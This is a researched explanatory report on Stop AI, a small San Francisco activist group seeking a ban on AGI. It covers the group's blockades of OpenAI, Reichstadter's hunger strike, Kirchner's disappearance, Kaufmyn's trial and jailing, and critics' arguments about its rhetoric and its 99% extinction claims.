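# Stop AI: press coverage, criticism and effectiveness of its civil disobedience

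## What is Stop AI, and how has the press reported it?

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent worldwide ban on the most capable kinds of artificial intelligence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. Its members practise civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law without violence, and accepting arrest, to press a political demand. They usually target OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and have blocked its doors several times. The group also drew attention in late 2025, when Kirchner disappeared and San Francisco police warned that he might be a danger to OpenAI's staff.

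Morgan (2026), who profiled Stop AI for the online magazine UnHerd, gave its goal as a binding international ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them. Stop AI's written proposal uses the term AGI more loosely, for any smarter-than-human AI. OpenAI similarly defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, a long report from the local public broadcaster. The press has sometimes overstated the group's demand. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, described it as a ban on developing artificial intelligence altogether.

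Kirchner defended the ban to KQED in February 2025 by arguing that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever, and that people have wiped out many less intelligent species. Members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and who has put the chance that it kills everyone at 20%. Morgan notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also acknowledged in 2023 that extinction risk from AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

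Stop AI stands out for how high it puts the risk from AI and how soon some of its members think disaster could come. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years before becoming an organiser, has spoken of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Not everyone in the group has shared that timeline. In autumn 2024 another organiser wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on an online forum for the effective altruism movement, which put the long-run risk above 99% but dismissed the idea that AGI could arrive within a year.

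The group has never been large. KQED described it as mostly people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved from Seattle. Reichstadter, in his forties, had left two teenage children in Miami. He had long experience of protest, including 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge in 2022 over abortion rights. The press usually names two founders, but Stop AI (2025) listed a third, Derek Allen, in a July press release. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that about 20 members stood on the steps of City Hall when Kaufmyn went on trial in 2026.

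### The break with PauseAI

Both founders came from PauseAI, a larger protest group that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. PauseAI wants to pause AI development until it is safe. Stop AI grew from an informal "No AGI" hashtag, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. No AGI and PauseAI worked together at first. They held a joint protest at OpenAI on 12 February 2024 to call on the company to halt its work on AGI and end its contracts with the Pentagon, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*.

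PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, and Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to take illegal direct action. PauseAI says its leaders refused to allow this, so the two men set up their own group. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told the magazine Fortune, "I kicked them out" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Morgan gives the same cause in a gentler account, in which the two men bonded over civil resistance and founded a group to practise it. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the new group began.

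Stop AI later quarrelled with much of the rest of the AI safety world. Transformer reported that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The effective altruism movement funds much AI safety work, and the speaker chaired a trust attached to Anthropic, an AI company founded with safety as its selling point. Two months later, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has spent years warning about AI.

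### The blockades

Stop AI began its campaign at OpenAI's premises in September 2024. According to a trial notice from the group, members blocked the road in front of 1515 3rd Street on 12 September and the entrance at 575 Florida Street on 24 September and 21 October. The notice lists Kirchner and Reichstadter as the defendants for all three blockades.

Stop AI planned for its members to be arrested. According to the organiser who wrote on the forum before the October sit-in, they would block the gate, go to jail, and block it again after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the legal argument that a defendant broke a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The organiser hoped that if a jury accepted this defence, members might be free to block AI offices and data centres as often as they liked.

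The blockade on 22 February 2025 took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, and he and others sat down in front of them. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the trial evidence summarised in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters stayed where they were.

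Accounts of what the police did next vary a little. The San Francisco District Attorney wrote that officers cited the protesters. KQED reported that officers detained several people, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing, citing the San Francisco Chronicle.

### From local curiosity to national story

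That Fox 11 item is typical of the early coverage. It draws on reporting by the Bay Area station KTVU and is a few short paragraphs long. It covers the arrests and the protesters' demand, includes one unnamed protester's remark about the lack of any proof of safety, and notes that OpenAI had not commented. Much of it, though, is about the death of a former OpenAI employee, which some people at the protest wanted investigated.

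In September 2025, Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic. Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered it. In November, an investigator for the defence climbed on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the incident made national headlines.

By Morgan's account, Reichstadter left Stop AI in August, amid internal disputes, before he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic. KALW (2025), a San Francisco public radio station, nevertheless listed the strike among the group's actions. Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with Stop AI in 2026, while the group wrote that April that it had removed both founders during 2025. Reporters seem to have kept treating Stop AI and its best-known activist as one well after the group had stopped doing so.

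### November 2025

By the time of the subpoena, members were arguing about what to tell the public. That autumn they had elected a new leader, Matthew "Yakko" Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction. Hall told The Daily Californian that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

The account of what happened next comes largely from Hall and other members, and no court has tested it. Kirchner was apparently frustrated by the softer message. According to Morgan, he stormed out of a planning meeting in November, returned later and asked for access to the group's funds. When he did not get it, he allegedly struck Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, and Stop AI expelled him.

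The defendants in the blockade case were due to speak outside the courthouse on the morning of 21 November. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduces the press invitation, which lists Kirchner among them. He did not appear for his court hearing that day either, and the judge issued a bench warrant. The same day, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reported that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices to "murder people". Headlines soon carried the starkest version of the police bulletin, as in Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, a retelling of a story in The Atlantic.

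Members of Stop AI say they knew of no specific threat. According to Morgan, one member had called the police as a precaution, to warn that Kirchner could pose a danger to people at AI labs. The reports of threats and the members' statement could both be true, since a caller outside the group may have heard something that members had not. But the threats are known publicly only through second-hand accounts from callers the press has not identified. City Journal reported a 911 call about a man making threats near an OpenAI office, but said it was unclear whether he was Kirchner.

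Two outlets made a stronger claim about a weapon than Stop AI did. In a statement posted on 22 November and quoted by KQED, the group said that the assault and Kirchner's remarks had led to a "fear that he might procure a weapon". City Journal reported this as a member who "refused to let him purchase a weapon with organization funds", and Transformer likewise wrote that the member had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. In Morgan's later and more detailed account, Kirchner asks for money, but there is no mention of a weapon. The group's quoted words support only a fear that he might buy a weapon, which is much weaker evidence than an attempt to buy one.

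There is no known report that Kirchner has been found. Hall spent two and a half weeks looking for him in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area, worried that Kirchner might hurt someone or be harmed himself, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, a digest of SFGATE reporting. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, when Goldman wrote. When Kaufmyn's trial opened that year, nobody in Stop AI had seen him, and Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch. Kirchner is not known to face any charges over the alleged assault or threats, only the misdemeanour charges from the blockades.

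### Five reports side by side

The disappearance changed what some of the coverage focused on, to varying degrees. The five reports below date from February 2025 to April 2026.

| Report | What prompted it | Who speaks | Reasons against conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox 11 Los Angeles, February 2025 | The chained doors at OpenAI | One unnamed protester, and the group's advance notice | Brief on both; much of the rest is about a former OpenAI employee |
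| City Journal, late 2025 | Kirchner's disappearance | Nobody interviewed; quotes from posts, the group's website and a podcast | The argument about AI gets one sentence in brackets |
| KQED, December 2025 | Reichstadter's arrest for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI | Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Kirchner, the last from an interview in February | Roughly half and half |
| Morgan, February 2026 | The hunger strike, and curiosity about the movement behind it | Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, both met in person | Mostly motives and strategy; about a fifth on Kirchner |
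| Goldman, April 2026 | An attack on Altman's home by a man who was not a member | PauseAI US, two outside researchers and one Stop AI co-leader | Almost all conduct; Stop AI's demand does not appear |

The occasion for a report seems to have shaped coverage of Stop AI more than the date did. Journalists covering a protest or an arrest had to explain what the protest was for, while those covering a threat or an attack focused on whether the activists were dangerous and treated their reasons as background. KQED published two weeks after the lockdown, but it mentioned the lockdown in only a few paragraphs and let the defendants explain at length why they thought the world was in danger. It could do this because its reporter had been at the February blockade with a camera and had interviewed Kirchner there.

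City Journal went furthest, calling Kirchner "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed", though it conceded the doubt over the 911 call in the same article. It skipped the group's arguments as too involved to go into, but credited Stop AI with publicising the disappearance and alerting the police. Politico's headline of 4 December 2025, listed among the references of the Wikipedia article *Stop AI*, was "The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate". Readers who discovered the group that month learned first that one of its founders might be violent.

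Five reports are a weak basis for claims about the press as a whole, and nobody appears to have counted the rest. There is only the impression of one local outlet that covered the group repeatedly. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, written after Kaufmyn's conviction, describes "scattered media attention" after the more spectacular protests of a few members. The group had promoted the trial as the first time a jury would hear about the extinction threat from AI. It opened with a press conference at City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn, who had learned the court date only the Thursday before, blamed the short notice and thought a lot of people were probably watching the livestream.

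## What did the hunger strike, the arrests and the trial achieve?

Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike drew far more reporters than the opening of Kaufmyn's trial, but Anthropic gave him nothing he asked for. He began his protest outside the company's building on Howard Street on 1 September 2025. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). The next day he delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing advanced AI and do everything in his power to stop the global race to build it. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted to meet him face to face and hear why he felt he had the right to endanger society, according to a California Insider interview.

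One man's fast was never likely to make a company give up its main line of work, but Reichstadter also failed to get the meeting he asked for, a much smaller request that would have taken perhaps an hour of Amodei's time. He ended the fast after 30 days without a response from Amodei because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

The strike did better as publicity, because Reichstadter's month outside the same office gave reporters more time to interview him than a blockade that ends in an afternoon. In *Defiance AI-o*, Wilkins interviewed him for Futurism on the ninth day about his goals. Two other men went on hunger strike in London that month, targeting Google DeepMind. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, later organised Stop the AI Race, a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that Reichstadter joined the march, which Trazzi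 called the biggest AI safety protest in US history. It may be the most lasting result of the 2025 strikes, though Trazzi might have organised a march anyway.

In late November 2026 Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old with no known connection to Stop AI, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic, this time against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Callender also wanted Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that the strike was in its tenth day on 2 December.

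It is unclear how much credit Stop AI deserves for this, since Morgan's profile in UnHerd (2026) says Reichstadter left the group before the strike began. However, Futurism's interview credits its picture partly to Stop AI. Perhaps the group kept promoting him after he left, or he stayed more involved than Morgan's account suggests. If Morgan has the date right, the strike is good evidence of the attention one determined protester can attract, but it doesn't show much about Stop AI.

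### The plan for a trial

Stop AI wanted its arrests to lead to a trial. The three defendants readily admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness rather than to prove their innocence. They also hoped to win with the necessity defence so that they could keep blocking the company. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* acknowledged that climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results, and promised testimony about other imminent harms as well as extinction.

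The necessity defence is hard to prove in California. Under the state's standard jury instruction, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and reasonably believed the act was necessary. They must also show that they did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided or contribute substantially to the emergency. Before the jury can consider the defence, the judge must decide whether there is enough evidence to support it.

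The February 2025 blockade fits these conditions poorly. OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so it is hard to identify a harm that chaining the doors prevented. The protesters could also have demonstrated legally on the public pavement. Even an acquittal would have achieved less than the group hoped, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent.

The case took far longer to reach a jury than members expected. Stop AI first announced a trial for 6 January 2025, over the blockades of 2024, and predicted a delay of a few weeks. In November 2025 the defendants were still waiting. The court moved the trial to 5 December and then to 29 January, and the verdict came in June 2026. By then Kirchner was missing, and Kaufmyn stood trial without her co-defendants. Reichstadter supported her on the steps of City Hall, so he was no longer in custody, but neither of Gazetteer SF's reports on her case explains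 what happened to the charges against him.

### The Altman subpoena

The defendants subpoenaed Sam Altman as a witness. The subpoena reached him on 3 November 2025 while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at San Francisco's Sydney Goldstein Theater. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

The legal purpose of calling Altman to testify was narrower. He has said that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn cited that remark as one of her reasons for the blockade. If he said something similar under oath, the defence could argue that the defendants' fear of AI was reasonable.

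Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. Gazetteer SF later reported that the subpoena was quashed in December but did not give the grounds. When her trial opened, Kaufmyn said her legal team hoped to reissue it, but the reports on the verdict mention no testimony from Altman.

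### The verdict and the sentence

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

One of those convictions, for interfering with a business, may have been dismissed. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count "because of first amendment issues". Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the other three, which fits her account. But Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, broadcast during Kaufmyn's jail term, still named interference among the charges. If Mishaan is right, the dismissal was the defence's one clear success in court.

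Begert's court sentenced Kaufmyn, one of the group's leaders, to 14 days in jail. Each day served counts as two, so she had seven days to serve, starting on 14 August. She had guessed she would get 30 days, and the maximum was a year. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The group had hoped a trial would leave its members free to block OpenAI's doors, but the court ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from the company's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order at the next court date. The reports on the sentence mention no appeal against the convictions.

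Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, testified as an expert witness. Kaufmyn said that, after his testimony, she was surprised to be found guilty on every count, and that the verdict "made me disappointed in humans".

It is unclear, though, whether Begert allowed the jury to consider necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", 2026) reported that the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which would mean that they had considered the question. Russell's appearance also suggests this, since an AI researcher would have little to add about who sat in front of a door. But ynet relied at least partly on American and British reports, and neither the District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF mentions a ruling on the defence. Russell's appearance also does not show how much he was allowed to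 tell the jury about extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge in a separate case, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, excluded that subject from Russell's expected testimony.

The gap matters because Stop AI wanted the trial to put the extinction threat before a jury. If the judge excluded the necessity defence, the jurors had to apply trespass law whatever they thought of AI. If he allowed it, they could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted, because Kaufmyn had legal ways to protest. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict sent "a resounding message" that protesters may not endanger public safety as a means to an end. She and Kaufmyn both seem to have read too much into four misdemeanour convictions.

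### Was Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI?

Kaufmyn's jailing drew attention that the trial had not. In August, outlets in Britain, Israel and the Arab world covered her sentence, and Democracy Now!, a US news programme, broadcast a call with her from San Francisco County Jail. She warned that AI might kill everyone, and also spoke about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the war in Gaza. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reports that a human rights group condemned her imprisonment and that supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

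IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described Kaufmyn as believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Democracy Now! used similar words, and much of this coverage relied on the claim. Taken literally, it is wrong, because Reichstadter was in the same county's jail eight months earlier. He was arrested on 4 December 2025 while protesting outside OpenAI's headquarters, apparently violating a judge's order to stay away, and records showed him held without bond the next day.

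Kaufmyn may still be the first person to serve a jail sentence after a conviction for protesting against the development of AI. Al Bawaba called hers the first conviction for any anti-AI activity, which is harder to believe. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that many Americans had by then been arrested at protests against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Those cases count only if a protest against a local data centre is a protest against AI.

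### Public concern about AI

The defendants said they wanted to raise awareness, so public opinion is a fairer test of their success than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The results below include those in its 2025 report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*.

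| Survey date | US adults surveyed | More concerned than excited | Stop AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | Did not exist |
| August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | Did not exist |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | About to begin its blockades |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | Four months after the chained doors |

Americans' concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT came out, before Stop AI existed, and barely changed while the group was blocking OpenAI's doors. The surveys therefore give no sign that the blockades increased it. The last survey came before the hunger strike, the subpoena and the trial, so the surveys can't show whether those had any effect.

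Pew's question also doesn't distinguish between reasons for concern, so a person who fears losing a job and a person who fears extinction can give the same answer. Nor does it measure salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds. Protesters could make AI more salient without changing the share of people who are worried about it.

Even if later surveys find a rise, it will be hard to credit Stop AI, because so much else was happening. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. These insiders'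 warnings probably reached far more people than a blockade by a couple of dozen activists.

Many people also dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Fortune (2026) cited its environmental effects and the automation of jobs, and described a broad hostility that had been building for years. OpenAI's work for the US military set off separate protests, which Platformer covered in *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. By August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow it.

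Cause and effect could also run the other way. When people are already worried about AI, more of them join protests and more editors want stories about the protesters. A survey that followed the same people over time and asked whether they had heard of the group would be much better evidence of Stop AI's effect than a national trend.

### Turnout and the move to City Hall

Stop AI's own crowds did not grow, despite almost two years of arrests and a good deal of publicity. About two dozen people took part in the protest of February 2025. About 20 members came to City Hall when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, and another crowd of about 20 came after she was sentenced. The online notice for the group's January 2025 trial date lists five attendees. These events are not directly comparable, since a press conference on a working day will not attract everyone who might come to a weekend blockade.

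People were clearly willing to protest against AI with other groups, and some to risk arrest, but few joined Stop AI. Platformer reported that hundreds had marched past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in one protest in early 2026. In August more than 30 student activists occupied a building in Washington that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. The police arrested 13 of them and ended the occupation after two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). In October a nationwide protest demanded a freeze on rapid AI development and included a rally at OpenAI's headquarters, which KQED covered in *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Gazetteer SF judged that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco despite the growing outcry over data centres. Its report on the trial's opening partly blamed the group itself, because it had a meagre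 online presence and its organisers could be hard to reach.

Besides Russell's support, the trial brought Stop AI the support of David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable. He spoke at the press conference before the trial and urged people to take direct, non-violent action. Stop AI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with the group.

After she was sentenced, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She said this shift had begun before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI. Her main hope was Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College. A city board cannot impose a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it could pass a resolution or press state and federal politicians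 to act, and a group of 20 people has a better chance of being heard there than in Congress.

Protests at the companies' offices have also continued. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) described the protesters as AI researchers and community members. Pho's report carries a Stop AI tag, which suggests that the group had some connection with the protest but does not show that its members were among those arrested.

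## What do critics say about its tactics and message, and how does it reply?

Stop AI's harshest critics think its language is dangerous, whatever its protests achieve. In December 2024, a year before Kirchner disappeared, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, asked on Twitter whether the movement was "creating the next Unabomber". The Unabomber was an American who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against technology. After the lockdown at OpenAI, Weiss-Blatt laid out her evidence in Techdirt, much of it public statements by the founders.

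Some of those remarks are hard to defend. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precautions proportionate to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He also said of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." That October, Kirchner said on a podcast that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. On its Twitter account, the group called Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". City Journal also describes street theatre in which someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

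Weiss-Blatt and City Journal argue that a disaffected young person, fixated on an abstract danger and sure of being right, may turn violent in a community that keeps raising the moral stakes. They do not accuse the group of ordering violence. Kirchner's own reasoning makes their claim more plausible. He said on the podcast that members did not care about their criminal records because they might all be dead soon. People who think this way have less reason to avoid not only chaining a door but also committing a much worse crime. According to Hall, Kirchner complained after the alleged assault that the movement was going too slowly and that nonviolence was not working, as someone who believed time was running out might well do.

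Weiss-Blatt also points to the Zizians, a small group interested in AI risk whose members have been linked to several killings. The killings add little to her case against Stop AI, because even City Journal, which largely shares her view of the group, thinks they had no direct connection with AI activism.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, made a milder prediction in 2025, warning that nobody should be surprised if people in that movement started talking about force, even "targeted killings", to prevent AGI. Torres mostly blamed the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The warning was not aimed at Stop AI. Transformer reported that Torres had appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posed in a Stop AI T-shirt.

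### The attack on Altman's home

The argument intensified again in April 2026. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Sam Altman's San Francisco home and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and faces state and federal charges. His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that a judge had set his preliminary hearing for 19 August. There is no known report of a trial or verdict.

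Moreno-Gama had been in touch with both of the main protest groups, though each says he was never a member. Stop AI says he joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped taking part several months before the attack. Goldman reported that he had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act".

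His contact with Stop AI was too brief to have taught him much, and his question suggests that he was already considering violence when he arrived. He was associated with PauseAI for longer, and PauseAI forbids illegal protest, so it is hard to blame illegal protest for the attack. Warnings of extinction are harder to rule out as an influence, because PauseAI makes them too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable, because the movement had raised the alarm before it built a broad coalition.

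But Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". She could be right, though her theory is as untested as Weiss-Blatt's.

### Does the talk cause the violence?

Stop AI's best answer to its critics is that its members did not cover up for their own founder, Kirchner. The day after the alleged assault, they called the police about him, but nothing came of it. They then kept the matter private for several days. When he missed his court hearing and they found his home unlocked and empty, they called the police again and warned security staff at the major AI companies. They ended their public statement with "We WILL win", which was an odd choice so soon after OpenAI had told frightened employees to stay indoors.

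The group also forbids violent talk, even as a joke. That rule sits badly with Reichstadter's remark about bullets, though Reichstadter has since left.

Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, has pointed out that many people who expect extinction would never act violently. That is true, but a message that is harmless to nearly everyone who hears it can still push one person in a hundred thousand to violence. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate groups that want to destroy technology with those that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment.

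To show that extinction talk causes violence, researchers would have to find more violence among people who heard a lot of it than among otherwise similar people who did not. They would also have to rule out that people already drawn to violence seek out apocalyptic movements. There are too few cases to do this statistically. The best evidence would come from individual histories, such as what Moreno-Gama read, when his views changed and what reasons he gave. Some of that might emerge at a trial. It is plausible that the rhetoric gave Kirchner a reason to abandon nonviolence, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

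Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Weiss-Blatt considers the forecasts misleading, so in her view activists would lose nothing by dropping them. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility would have more to lose by staying quiet. Stop AI could still keep the warning and drop the accusation of murder. Many experts also think AI might kill everyone, but the accusation implies that OpenAI's staff want people dead, and there is no evidence of that motive.

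### Breaking the law

PauseAI objects to Stop AI's methods more than to its fears. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that her group's lobbying in Washington was "democratic change through democratic means". Its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and stay nonviolent. At its protests, organisers turn away signs that show blood or could be read as a threat, and one volunteer keeps the pavement clear. PauseAI counts damage to property as violence. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, has said its protests do not stop people from going to work.

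After the jury convicted Kaufmyn, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, objected to the group's tactics on grounds of public safety. Chaining a door is much riskier than sitting in front of it, because a chained door is a hazard to anyone inside. OpenAI's offices were closed when the doors were chained, but the protesters could not be certain that nobody, such as a guard or a cleaner, was inside.

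In its press release for the October 2024 sit-in, Stop AI claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Ellen made a more modest claim in a forum post, arguing that a few people could make trouble for OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together to restrict its data, uses and hardware.

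The group also claimed a democratic mandate. It cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and accused OpenAI and the government of ignoring that majority. Ellen conceded that most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet, and that clicking an answer in a poll takes little commitment. The blockades are therefore partly an attempt to build the public will that the group said already existed.

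One reader complained that the post explained at length why AI would kill everyone but left readers to work out why disruption would help. Ellen agreed, blamed a lack of time, and cited as precedents the British climate group Just Stop Oil and the Children's March, the 1963 civil rights protest in Birmingham, Alabama. The Birmingham comparison is too generous to Stop AI, which had a couple of dozen people outside the office of one company in a worldwide AI race. In Birmingham, thousands of children marched, and the authorities they confronted had the power to end segregation in the city.

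Members also consulted *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), in which the American political scientist Gene Sharp catalogued the tactics of peaceful resistance. His list includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment", which together nearly describe Stop AI's plan. Sharp argued that such tactics work because rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule, and lose power when enough people withdraw it. OpenAI depends on its engineers, investors, customers and suppliers. Stop AI's members were none of these, so they could briefly obstruct the company but had no cooperation to withdraw.

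Elmore and PauseAI seem to have the stronger argument about the blockades themselves. Whether such protests also discredit moderate campaigners, or make them look more reasonable, is a separate question.

### A 99% risk and a three-year deadline

Even people who admired the group's courage disliked how it described the danger. In its press release for the October sit-in, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. One sympathetic commenter on the LessWrong version of Ellen's post warned that Stop AI's natural allies in PauseAI would now have to say they agreed with the group except about extinction being certain. Others said the writing read like the work of cranks.

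Ellen's argument for the figure is roughly that nobody can prove in advance that AGI will stay safe, and that no control system can track all the effects of a machine that keeps changing itself. Over time, Ellen argues, the parts and programs best at maintaining and copying themselves will spread and reshape the world to suit hardware, which tolerates heat and chemicals that would kill people. Ellen concludes that some failure will eventually be lethal.

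Ellen's 99% figure depends mostly on the words "long enough". If the chance of extinction is the same small number *p* every year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the total passes 99% after about 460 years, so a person could accept Ellen's number and still think disaster in the next decade unlikely. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk does not keep falling. One commenter objected that in semiconductor factories people and automated systems notice and correct errors, so failures do not accumulate until everyone is dead. Ellen replied that such factories stay safe partly because they need living workers, and that a self-sufficient AGI would not need them. This is a fair reason to worry, but it falls well short of justifying 99% confidence.

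Stop AI's website later set a much tighter timetable. City Journal quoted it as seeking a ban "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years", which would mean between late 2026 and late 2028, counting from the article's publication. A short deadline gives people a reason to act now, but the group can be proved wrong when it passes. Ellen worried that people would ridicule the group if that happened.

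Stop AI's original website warned of runaway self-improvement and doom from any AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), according to Techdirt. OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed that mark in 2020, four years before Stop AI existed, and the group eventually dropped the claim.

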